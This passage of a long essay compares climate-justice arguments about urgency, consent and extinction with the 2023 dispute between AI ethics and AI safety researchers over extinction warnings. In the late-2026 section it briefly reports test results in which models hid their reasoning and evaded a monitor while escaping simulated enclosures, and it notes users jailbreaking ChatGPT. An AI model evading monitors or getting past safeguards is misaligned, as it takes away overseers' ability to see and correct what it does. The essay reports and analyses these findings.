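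This is strong evidence that a climate scheme can involve grave injustice, but weaker evidence that a sense of urgency caused it. The Ugandan authorities evicted the Benet to create a national park, and governments in many places have carried out such evictions without mentioning the climate. The Dutch power companies weren't acting as though time was short either, since an offset lets a company keep emitting. Whyte's diagnosis fits Celilo Falls better, because politicians there openly appealed to an emergency.

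He uses the Site C dam in British Columbia to argue that ignoring justice can also be bad climate policy. He writes that the dam violates treaty rights and will produce so much electricity that it pushes some First Nations' own renewable projects out of the market.

### Trust, consent and deadlines

Whyte proposes "coordination" as an alternative to crisis thinking. He takes the idea partly from an Anishinaabe story, recorded by Basil Johnston, in which the animals grow tired of serving humans who mistreat them and hold a meeting to win their freedom. Humans can't live without the animals, so they face an ecological crisis caused by their own abuse of the relationship. On this view, repairing the relationship is part of solving the crisis and can't wait until afterwards.

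Whyte uses "kinship" to mean relationships of care, consent and reciprocity that extend well beyond the family. These relationships are useful because people who trust one another can act together when circumstances change. When the United States relocated indigenous families to cities in the mid-twentieth century, certain households gave newcomers food, somewhere to sleep and a link to their homelands. The scholar Susan Lobo associates these households with "urban clan mothers". Whyte made a similar point about climate policy in a 2019 interview with National Observer, saying that paying to keep forests standing won't work if relations between the state and the people who live in the forest are "poisonous".

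One objection is that trust takes years to build, and some harms can only be prevented by acting before a deadline. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so a reconciliation in 2060 won't remove what people emitted in the meantime. Many of the people whose consent Whyte wants to protect are among those who would suffer most from a missed deadline.

Whyte accepts much of this. His *Too late for indigenous climate justice* (2020) reports that the indigenous climate justice movement agrees "resolutely" that action is urgent. But he thinks colonialism long ago pushed relations between peoples past a "relational tipping point", like the point after which an ice sheet can't recover. Repair may now be too slow to prevent some of the dangers. In Vice's *The Climate Tipping Point Nobody's Talking About*, he asked what could be done about such damaged relationships in the short term and said he was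 "pretty pessimistic".

He was more hopeful in 2026, when the hosts of Overthink's *Climate Action with Kyle Whyte* asked how to balance urgency against consent. He answered that "the consent way is faster". He argued that companies and governments that impose carbon schemes on people provoke distrust and uproar, and that the schemes go out of fashion before anyone has shown that they work. The Yurok tribe took the time to win the support of its own members and its neighbours, and secured the return of forest that protects a salmon river and stores carbon.

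One success chosen to support the claim can't establish that projects with consent are generally faster. That would require comparing many projects with and without consent, including how long they took and how many collapsed. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Whyte's earlier pessimism. Consent may well save time where people already trust each other, as they largely do within a tribe, but he argued in 2020 that indigenous peoples and governments mostly don't. Consent also requires that a community be free to refuse. If it does refuse, Whyte would not sacrifice the relationship for speed, so he has to accept that some carbon-saving projects won't happen.

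The objection is weaker than it looks, however, because a deadline for cutting emissions doesn't determine who must make the cuts or on whose land. The Dutch power companies could have met any target by burning less fuel at home, without needing anything from the Benet. A deadline conflicts with consent only when it can't be met without a particular project on a particular people's land. Anyone who uses urgency to override a refusal should have to show that there is no other way to meet the deadline.

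### Peoples whose worlds have already ended

In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), Whyte objects to stories that set the catastrophe in the future. He argues that colonised peoples have already been through much of what others dread. He quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that Native Americans "have seen the end of their respective worlds", and the activist Lee Sprague, who says that his people's ancestors would have considered the present a dystopia.

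Some of this is meant literally. The botanist Robin Kimmerer describes how the Potawatomi had to move in the nineteenth century from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different. She writes that today's warming is "once again" a case of forced adaptation. Whyte adds, drawing on conversations with the policy analyst Preston Hardison, that when a people loses all access to a plant or animal it depends on, the effect can be comparable to extinction, even if the species thrives elsewhere.

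Humanity survived all of these events, so they were not existential in the species-wide sense, but they were in the broader sense, which covers threats to a single community or nation. Tuvalu, for example, is a Pacific state of roughly 10,000 people living on islands a few metres above the sea. If the sea made it uninhabitable, the country would be gone, along with much of what its people share, yet Tuvaluans make up less than one in 500,000 of the world's population. A Tuvaluan minister who calls climate change an existential threat and a longtermist who says it isn't one may therefore agree about every fact and differ only in which sense of "existential" they are using.

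Still, the end of a world can leave survivors who remember it and may rebuild some of it, while human extinction leaves nobody. The broader usage can hide this difference. People can't learn from past dispossession how to recover from extinction, but they can learn a great deal from it about the far likelier disasters that some people live through. Whyte complains that those who write about the coming apocalypse seldom ask about it. Critics of AI extinction warnings have drawn on colonial history to raise a similar objection.

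### Why theories of climate justice leave extinction out

Philosophers of climate justice hardly mention extinction, though activists talk about it often. McLaughlin attributes this to how the philosophers frame the problem. They distinguish the burdens of climate impacts from those of cutting emissions and adapting, and they argue mostly about how to share the latter. Sharing those burdens first requires a limit on how much warming is permissible, which the philosopher Simon Caney calls the Just Target.

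Philosophers disagree about where to set the limit on warming. Caney's more demanding proposal is that warming must not worsen inequality within or between generations. A more modest one is that it must not deprive anyone, now or later, of basic goods such as food, education and health care. Darrel Moellendorf proposes what most people in the field consider the least demanding standard, that climate impacts must not set back the fight against global poverty. All three standards rule out warming far milder than would threaten the species, so if everyone met their duties under any one of them, the question of extinction would not arise.

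But governments haven't done their duty. Moellendorf himself thinks that warming above 1.5°C would be impermissible and that the world probably can't now stay below it without large-scale geoengineering. McLaughlin therefore thinks that philosophers need a "nonideal" theory, a theory of what people should do when others fail to comply, and that extinction may have a place in it. The case for including extinction doesn't depend on its being likely. McLaughlin doesn't think it is, but argues that nobody can confidently rule it out.

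The two literatures differ in tone as much as in content. Henry Shue, a leading philosopher of climate justice, calls political action on climate change "shamefully and pathetically unambitious" and blames "callous and corrupt politicians". MacAskill writes that "we are making great progress on climate change". McLaughlin points out that longtermists don't deny that the world will miss its targets by a wide margin, so both sides are describing the same record. Longtermists also try to keep the subject out of party politics. Ord warns against apportioning blame and says that making humanity's survival a cause for one political side "would be a disaster".

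That is close to what Logan said about the wheat farmer. Ord thinks climate change is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas XR America treated it as a threat to everyone's survival, but both concluded that efforts to save humanity should avoid taking political sides. So a person's estimate of the danger doesn't explain why they leave out blame. They seem to do so because they believe people will unite around survival but divide over responsibility.

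### Extinction as a reason to protest

McLaughlin considers three ways of giving extinction a place in climate justice and has doubts about all of them. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has a value of its own, apart from the welfare of its members, which gives each generation a reason to keep it going. On this view, those who cause dangerous warming would wrong humanity as well as their victims. McLaughlin replies that in any realistic scenario the suffering would matter far more than this additional wrong. Frick's examples of what is valuable about humanity include rational thought and scientific knowledge, and such a list may reflect one culture's idea of what people are for.

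Samuel Scheffler argues that if we learned humanity would die out soon after us, we would struggle to see the point of much that we do. On this view, climate change might wrong people alive now by making their lives feel meaningless. The evidence so far is mixed. In a large survey, many young people associated their distress about the climate with a belief that humanity is doomed, but their fear and anger hadn't generally turned into the apathy Scheffler describes. They may also be afraid for themselves and their families, which has little to do with the fate of the species.

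McLaughlin finds the third proposal the most promising, which is that the worst climate change could do should affect what people may do to resist it. Andreas Malm, for example, defends sabotaging fossil fuel infrastructure and letting down the tyres of high-emitting SUVs, as long as the owners are told, because he thinks property rights can't outweigh a threat to everything people value. McLaughlin notes that injustice alone could justify some protest of this kind. Even John Rawls, whose theory is strict about lawbreaking, required protesters to be civil only in a society that was already nearly just. A danger of extinction matters to how far protesters may go.

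McLaughlin warns that appealing to extinction "can look like a blank cheque". Supporters of geoengineering also say that the emergency leaves no choice, and climate philosophers have criticised them for it. Militant action by a small group might scare people away from the mass movement that others think is needed. McLaughlin leaves these questions open.

Whyte's examples suggest one limit on what an emergency can justify. The dam at Celilo Falls and the plantation on Mount Elgon put the burden of an emergency on people who had done little to create it and had no power to refuse. Malm's example of deflating tyres puts a much smaller burden on people whose cars are part of the cause. If a threat to everyone justifies imposing burdens on anyone, it should justify imposing them first on those most responsible, and working out who they are means arguing about social justice. On this view, a warning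 of extinction strengthens a claim of justice, because it makes the wrong more serious and gives people more justification for resisting it.

Some activists combine demands for justice with warnings of extinction. Extinction Rebellion US calls for reparations and the prevention of human extinction in a single sentence of its fourth demand. In an open letter that McLaughlin quotes, Nemonte Nenquimo, an indigenous leader from Ecuador, accuses Western civilisation of "killing life on Earth". She wrote it to defend her people's rivers, forests and way of life, and addressed it to the world leaders she wanted to hold to account.

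## The AI extinction warnings of 2023 and the reply from AI ethics researchers

Nenquimo addressed her letter to the people she held responsible. The open letters about AI from the spring of 2023 were mostly written on behalf of humanity as a whole, and AI ethics researchers began objecting within days.

### The pause letter and its first footnote

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) provoked Gebru and her colleagues. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including Elon Musk, Tallinn and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the letter. The signatories asked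 whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

The letter's first footnote, which lists research on the "profound risks" of AI, begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. The paper warns that large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, absorb the prejudices in that text. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When researchers typed "the white man worked as", the model continued with a police officer,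 a judge and the president of the United States. After "the Black man worked as", it continued with "a pimp for 15 years". Filtering the training text doesn't fully solve the problem, because a filter that removes slurs also removes passages in which gay people proudly use those words about themselves.

The signatories had cited Gebru's work in support of a warning she didn't share, and she and her co-authors replied on 31 March. They wrote that the letter addresses "none of the ongoing harms" from AI, and listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. "None" is too strong, because the signatories worry about machine-made propaganda and call for watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and an end to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues say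 they agree with the call for watermarks. But the letter doesn't mention the exploited workers or the artists whose work companies took.

The two groups also disagree about who is in charge of the technology. The signatories describe an "out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody can reliably control, and they want to give society "a chance to adapt". Gebru and colleagues reply that companies are making choices for profit and could make different ones. In their view, talk of digital minds leads people to hold the software responsible instead of its builders. They would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do. They also want the people AI already affects to have a say, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering violent content.

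Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" and that the letter promotes priorities that benefit the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation is one of the institute's major donors.

### Hinton's remark about Gebru

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, hadn't signed the pause letter. He thought the Chinese would continue if Americans stopped. In early May he left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about the danger. A presenter on PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) introduced him as someone who believes AI may be an even more urgent threat than climate change.

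Gebru had also worked at Google, where she helped lead an AI ethics team. In late 2020, the company asked its employees to take their names off the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, and she left in the dispute that followed. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. When CNN (2023) asked Hinton whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers like her, he said that their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. He also said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

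Mitchell, who had also worked at Google, told Fortune (2023) she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out while he held a position of power there. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that he was on an "autumn-years redemption tour". Hinton later answered more fully in Rolling Stone India, saying that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet about her departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He still considered machines smarter than people a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he said those problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

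His critics complained that he had failed in 2020 to support a colleague who took a risk, and they also disputed how he ranked the dangers. The first complaint would be fair even if he was right about the danger, but it has no bearing on whether his ranking was right.

Hinton also told CNN that if AI threatens to take over, "we're all in the same boat", as in a nuclear war, so China and the United States should be able to reach an agreement. Like Ord and Logan, he was appealing to a common danger to bring together people who distrust each other. The phrase accurately describes extinction, but not how the risk arises. A few companies are taking the risk, and most of the people who would die have no say in the matter and own no shares in those companies.

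On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some signatories ran the companies building the technology, which now gave the interests claim an obvious target.

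### Harms with numbers attached

AI ethics researchers could point to measurements. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had tested software that classifies faces, and Rolling Stone India reports that it misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of white men. The systems' training data had included too few dark faces. Matching a face to a police photograph is a different task from classifying it, so these figures don't show how often the police arrest the wrong person. But in 2023 Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in custody in Detroit after a false match. The city was then facing three lawsuits over such arrests.

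A much deadlier case from 2026 is harder to attribute. In the war on Iran that began that February, the United States used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the software's part in the deaths was still unknown. Gebru and colleagues' demand that companies document their systems and answer for the results would matter a good deal in a case like this.

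### Finite attention

In June 2023 the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the case for the displacement claim in more detail. It starts from the premise that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers. Public attention also tends to collect in one place, because people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Calling AI extinction a "global priority" means asking for a large share of that attention. Richards and colleagues expect this to come at the expense of work on surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, as well as on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

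Their most convincing example is a conflict between two policies. A government that feared an uncontrollable AI might stop companies from releasing their models for anyone to download. That rule could make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI systems and for small firms to compete with large ones. The measure against extinction would then hinder efforts to reduce present harm, even if money and attention were unlimited.

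The argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms is weaker. Attention is limited, but people who start worrying about AI extinction may not have been thinking about biased hiring software before. Only surveys and experiments can show what one worry displaces.

Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI is too unlikely to be a global priority, though they don't oppose all research on it. They compare it to an asteroid strike, on which society sensibly spends much less than on clean energy. They argue that a hostile AI would have reason to keep humanity alive because it would need people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, much as we need plants for oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and each step towards one would be a "checkpoint", a chance to notice the danger and stop.

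Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably get the resources it needed by manipulating us. The safest checkpoint is the decision whether to build one, and they point out that the pause letter was an attempt to use such a checkpoint. The letter also weakens another argument from Richards and colleagues, who ask why researchers who believe in the danger don't want to halt AI research, and suspect that most of them don't really believe in it. Bengio and Russell had publicly asked for a partial halt two months before the extinction statement.

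The essay argues against regulating AI as strictly as nuclear weapons, and its co-author Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Anyone who scrutinizes Altman's warning because of his interests has the same reason to scrutinize this essay's reassurance.

### Donors and ideologies

Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach described a possible motive six months before the pause letter, in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022). They imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. To avoid regulation of the present harm, the billionaire promotes thinkers who worry about the later one, and the public relaxes because someone seems to be dealing with the big threat. Kaspersen and Wallach have no doubt that philosophers like MacAskill mean well. But they note that institutes studying existential risk from AI get much of their money from billionaires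 who are also developing AI, while funding for research on harmful products already in use is very hard to find.

The pause letter doesn't fit this strategy well. A halt to training would have hurt investors immediately, and the signatories also asked for new regulators and for liability. The extinction statement of May 2023 fits better, because it did not commit the executives who signed it to anything.

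Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL bundle*, trace the problem to ideas as well as money. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are movements with high hopes for technology. Gebru and Torres argue that the project of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as a person, grew out of these movements, and that the movements inherited much from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. On this account, people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner belong to the same tradition. Torres expects the first group to join the second as soon as its members think they have made AGI safe.

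Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, concedes some evidence for the last point. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and then kept racing. He objects to the rest as "grievance archaeology", and accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's remark to Rolling Stone without his concession that bias needs urgent attention. Balwit had made a similar complaint about Torres's quotations from Bostrom.

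An idea's eugenic origins don't show that it is false, for the reason Klement gives. But *The TESCREAL bundle* also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on them. Engineers test a system by checking whether it meets its specification. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build AI only for defined tasks.

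### Whose fears set the agenda

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, extend the distribution claim beyond rich countries. They quote Mollema's earlier argument that the existential-risk framing of wealthy parties in the global North brings more investment into the digital economy "with colonial injustices as collaterals". They are concerned about the people harmed in the meantime as the AI industry grows, and don't say that extinction would matter less to poor countries. Kenyan workers reported severe trauma after reading and watching accounts of murder and child abuse to help train ChatGPT to recognise such material. Rolling Stone India reports that some of them were paid as little as $1.32 an hour.

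The weakest part of the argument is the claim that fear of extinction attracts investment. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, which would explain the Kenyan workers' conditions equally well.

Gwagwa and Mollema make a stronger argument about rules. The United States dominates software, China infrastructure and Europe legislation, so most African countries can only import all three. They cautiously compare this with colonial powers imposing their customs on the people they ruled. Chatbots trained mostly on Western text may carry Western assumptions into places that did not choose them, and misinformation does more damage where regulators are weak. They find the usual focus on immediate harms nearly as parochial as the focus on extinction, since both reflect the worries of people in rich countries.

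They also say that existential risks "should not be downplayed entirely". They want a United Nations agreement on digital technology that prioritizes fears by their probability and consequences, not by who holds them. Existential-risk researchers could accept that rule as it stands. Applying it would require estimating how probable each feared outcome is.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and signed the pause letter, thinks the sceptics have the burden of proof the wrong way round. He argues in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way, treating many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts lean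 the other way, because they treat convicting an innocent person as the worse error.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For a danger to 8 billion people Price looks for a stricter standard, and finds one in commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is

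3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million,

which he rounds to 1 in 10 million. He treats this as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end the species. On that standard it isn't enough to call extinction "extremely unlikely", as Richards and colleagues do. They would have to show that it is less likely than a serious accident on a single flight. Price thinks Nature's editors, who had no such evidence, were "little short of reckless".

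He answers the objection that this is Pascal's mugging by saying that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Belfield made a similar reply on Ord's behalf.

The principle is sound, but it settles less than Price suggests. It can show that a risk deserves attention, but not how high to rank it. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, which is ample reason to have someone look into the danger but hardly enough to put it ahead of malaria or flooding. Richards and colleagues, who accept some research on extinction, were arguing about rank. The response also matters, because a false alarm does little harm if it leads to funding a few research institutes but a lot if it leads to banning the open release of models. Price himself wants a research community that works on present and future dangers together.

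### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues examine the four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Their reply on investment concerns ChatGPT.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the charge that executives dominate the debate by pointing out that academics and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. Executives in other industries have long influenced policy, and those in tobacco and energy used that influence to play risks down. AI companies also show little sign of steering the public towards future dangers. In 2024 Google withdrew an image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The same year, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's contracts kept employees from telling regulators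 about safety risks, a policy that would make little sense if the company wanted the public to focus on those risks.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

These examples show that concern about extinction hasn't pushed everything else off the agenda. They don't test the more modest claim that present harms would have received more attention without it, because nobody can observe what California's legislature would have done if it had never debated the vetoed bill. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.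 They also grant that the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety emphasised existential risk, but compare this to a climate summit that concentrates on warming and leaves out habitat loss. Critics would answer that they object to the organisers' choice of subject.

The paper also examines the argument that we don't need to study superintelligence because all AI disasters result from human failings, such as greed and carelessness, that we should be correcting anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the worst cases to find out which failings matter most. And if every possible disaster counts as human failing, the advice to correct human failings is empty.

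### Is the hostility mutual?

Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, expected to find safety and ethics researchers telling each other to be quiet, but he found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. In his experience, safety researchers almost never mind the work ethicists do and are only frustrated that ethicists want them to stop talking about extinction.

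That may be true without showing that one side is more tolerant, because people who already get press coverage and summits don't need to ask anyone to step aside. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers have had their concerns dismissed as "pet issues" or quarrels about status, and some have suffered professionally for raising them.

Häggström thinks the dispute depends mainly on whether the danger is real, and he complains that ethicists who deny it rarely say why. He then looks for psychological explanations, one of which is that people used to seeing every problem as a conflict between the privileged and the marginalised struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody. He calls this speculative, and like tracing AI safety back to eugenics, it explains where a view comes from without showing whether it is true.

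His discussion of his own side's mistakes is more useful. He had often defended AI safety by appealing to the vast number of future people. He still thinks that argument is valid, but he now thinks it's better to stress the danger to people alive today when speaking publicly, because talk of distant generations may suggest that the matter isn't urgent.

### The warnings in late 2026

In 2023 Whittaker called existential risk from AI a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". That description is now much harder to defend. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks, largely in software, that a model can complete at least half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March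 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling every 3.6 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models had.

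None of this shows that extinction is likely. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, and its best guess was that the claim was right. But METR gave the models' limited abilities as the main reason, ahead of any safeguards or training, and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. That doubt is a problem for the argument from checkpoints, which assumes that people will notice in time. Tests of software skills don't bear on Richards and colleagues' separate point that AI depends on human industry.

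The four claims fare differently if the danger is real:

| Claim | A critic's version | If the danger is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | Gebru and colleagues: worry about exploitation today, not "imaginary" minds | Much weaker, though present harms still need attention |
| Distribution | Gwagwa and Mollema: rich countries' fears set the agenda | Unaffected |
| Displacement | Richards and colleagues: extinction uses up finite attention | May still be true, but some displacement could be worth it |
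| Interests | Carnegie Council: donors gain when the public looks to the future | Unaffected, since a true warning can also be profitable |

Some of the critics' recent work already relies on claims that don't require the extinction warnings to be wrong. Silva and Oduro's 2026 finding that AI safety papers never name Black communities would be just as troubling if every warning of catastrophe were correct. Gebru and colleagues' original reply demanded disclosure, company accountability for products, and a say for the people affected, and these demands would still apply too. A regulator worried about losing control of AI would also want the first two.

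Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose. Their argument has become stronger now that METR reports that the abilities of general-purpose models are getting harder to measure. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build AI only for defined tasks and give up on AGI altogether, which would be stricter than anything in the pause letter, whose signatories asked for a six-month pause.

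## The argument that climate researchers do not quarrel this way

People in both camps want limits on AI, so the hostility between them can look unnecessary. Defenders of AI safety often make this point by comparing AI with climate science. In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) wrote that scientists who study the present effects of warming don't "bitterly condemn" those who study its long-term effects, and that scientists who model the worst cases don't accuse people working on heatwaves of wasting their time. She thought the AI field would be "much healthier" if it were similar.

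Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports another version of the argument without endorsing it. This version is common among people who fear extinction from AI. They ask whether work on the long-term harms of climate change dangerously distracts from air pollution and oil spills, expecting the answer to be no, and think the same answer should apply to AI. Lovely also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who admitted in 2022 that some people working on long-term AI policy do "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" AI's immediate problems.

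The climate field is less peaceful than either version implies. Piper was writing about researchers, and she may be right about them, but activists and donors have quarrelled a good deal over justice and extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI researchers, too, seldom attack the other side in their papers. Some of the contrast may therefore come from comparing climate scientists at work with AI researchers in the press. Bristow and colleagues use the climate debate as a warning, because they think division and politicisation have weakened the collective response to climate change.

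The comparison also leaves out the climate claims that most resemble warnings of extinction from AI. Roger Hallam's statement that everyone would die within 30 years is much closer to those warnings than a forecast of sea levels in 2100 is, and Extinction Rebellion's talk of extinction did provoke complaints from people who were already suffering.

### Why the calm proves little

Grunewald, an AI governance researcher whose 2023 post Häggström cites, examined whether attention to existential risk had harmed work on present problems. His search and funding data suggested that it hadn't. The climate comparison would have helped his case, but he found it unconvincing. He argued that nearly all environmentalists who worry about today's heatwaves also worry about future warming, so almost none would call future warming a distraction. In AI, by contrast, many people care about present harms but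 doubt the more speculative ones.

Grunewald added that the few environmentalists who care mainly about immediate problems complain that climate change gets all the attention. He didn't count them, so this is only an impression. His main point doesn't depend on it, because people can agree that two problems matter while work on one still takes money from the other. A town where everyone wants both a school and a hospital may run out of money before it builds the hospital, even though nobody calls the school a distraction.

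### Soot and carbon dioxide from one chimney

Air pollution is a good place to look for this kind of silent displacement. Santosh Harish, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for air quality in South Asia, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that air pollution causes about 6.67 million deaths a year, roughly 12% of all deaths. According to *Air pollution, the leading health threat and how to tackle it*, from EPIC at the University of Chicago, air pollution shortens global life expectancy by more than two years but gets comparatively little funding and policy attention.

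A coal-fired power station causes both kinds of harm, and closing it stops both. Its soot and sulphur dioxide pollute the air that people nearby breathe now, and its carbon dioxide will warm the planet for centuries.

Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, suggested to Harish that even people who care only about carbon might have done better to campaign for clean air. It is hard to persuade voters to cut carbon because the benefits are spread across the whole world and take decades to arrive. Soot falls out of the air quickly, so people who live near a polluting plant breathe cleaner air soon after it closes. In *David Wallace-Wells on the ravages of air pollution*, the host of Volts cites research finding that the economic benefits of cleaner air far exceed the cost of switching to clean energy. On those figures, even someone who didn't believe in global warming would have a good reason to close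 the plant.

Harish doesn't think climate change pushed air pollution aside. Environmental groups in the United States and Europe moved from air pollution to climate change, but only after the air had become much cleaner and people had become harder to rouse about it. In India, he said, campaigners never forgot air pollution and looked for measures with "co-benefits", such as public transport that improves city life while cutting emissions. He sees a growing case for rich countries to return to air pollution, because researchers keep finding harm at levels that once seemed safe. The World Health Organization has cut its guideline for fine particles from 10 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre.

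The order of events supports Harish, but it can't show how clean the air would be if climate change had never become the main environmental cause. Steady attention from campaigners also doesn't guarantee results. By his figures, air pollution kills about 98 per 100,000 people a year in India and 11 in Britain.

The coal plant is also an unusually convenient example. Its owner could keep it open and install equipment that removes the soot and sulphur but not the carbon dioxide, which would help the neighbours but not the climate. One of the largest sources of exposure to air pollution in India is the wood and dung that households burn, which a campaign against coal wouldn't affect. So even when two harms have the same source, the people worried about each will agree on only some remedies.

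### Whether AI's present and future harms share a cause

Piper described the alignment problem as "the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large", because in both cases people hand decisions to systems they don't fully understand and can't always audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, made a similar argument in December 2022, soon after users found ways to make ChatGPT produce racist slurs and drug recipes despite OpenAI's safeguards. Alexander concluded that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs", and that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them should therefore be on the same side.

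Someone who replied to Piper in an Effective Altruism Forum post, also titled *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, thought she had this "exactly wrong". In their view, bias is a bounded problem, while an AI that escaped control could do almost anything, including things unrelated to discrimination. They still wanted the two fields to cooperate, but as groups with different problems that can trade favours.

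Alexander's explanation works for harm from systems that misbehave, but not for harm from systems that do exactly what their owners want, as when a government uses accurate face recognition to track dissidents. Better control over AI would make that government more effective. The Kenyan workers' low pay had nothing to do with a loss of control either.

Present harms and catastrophic risks are much more closely connected in climate change than in AI. Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, compares the two fields in *Governing the Unprecedented*. Her climate harms range from extreme weather through damaged ecosystems to the collapse of ocean currents, and her AI harms from biased decisions through concentrated power to systems beyond human control. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today adds to the risk of all of these climate harms. AI has no equivalent, since an engineer can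 remove a bias from a hiring system without making an AI takeover any less likely.

AI's harms do come from the same industry. Lovely's later book, *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), is about AI companies' race to replace human beings, and Gebru and colleagues also blame companies that put profit first. That common source makes AI more like Lovely's example of oil spills and warming than Piper's example of heatwaves now and heatwaves later. The two camps share an opponent, but beating it on one issue wouldn't necessarily help with the other.

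### Whether both sides believe in the future harm

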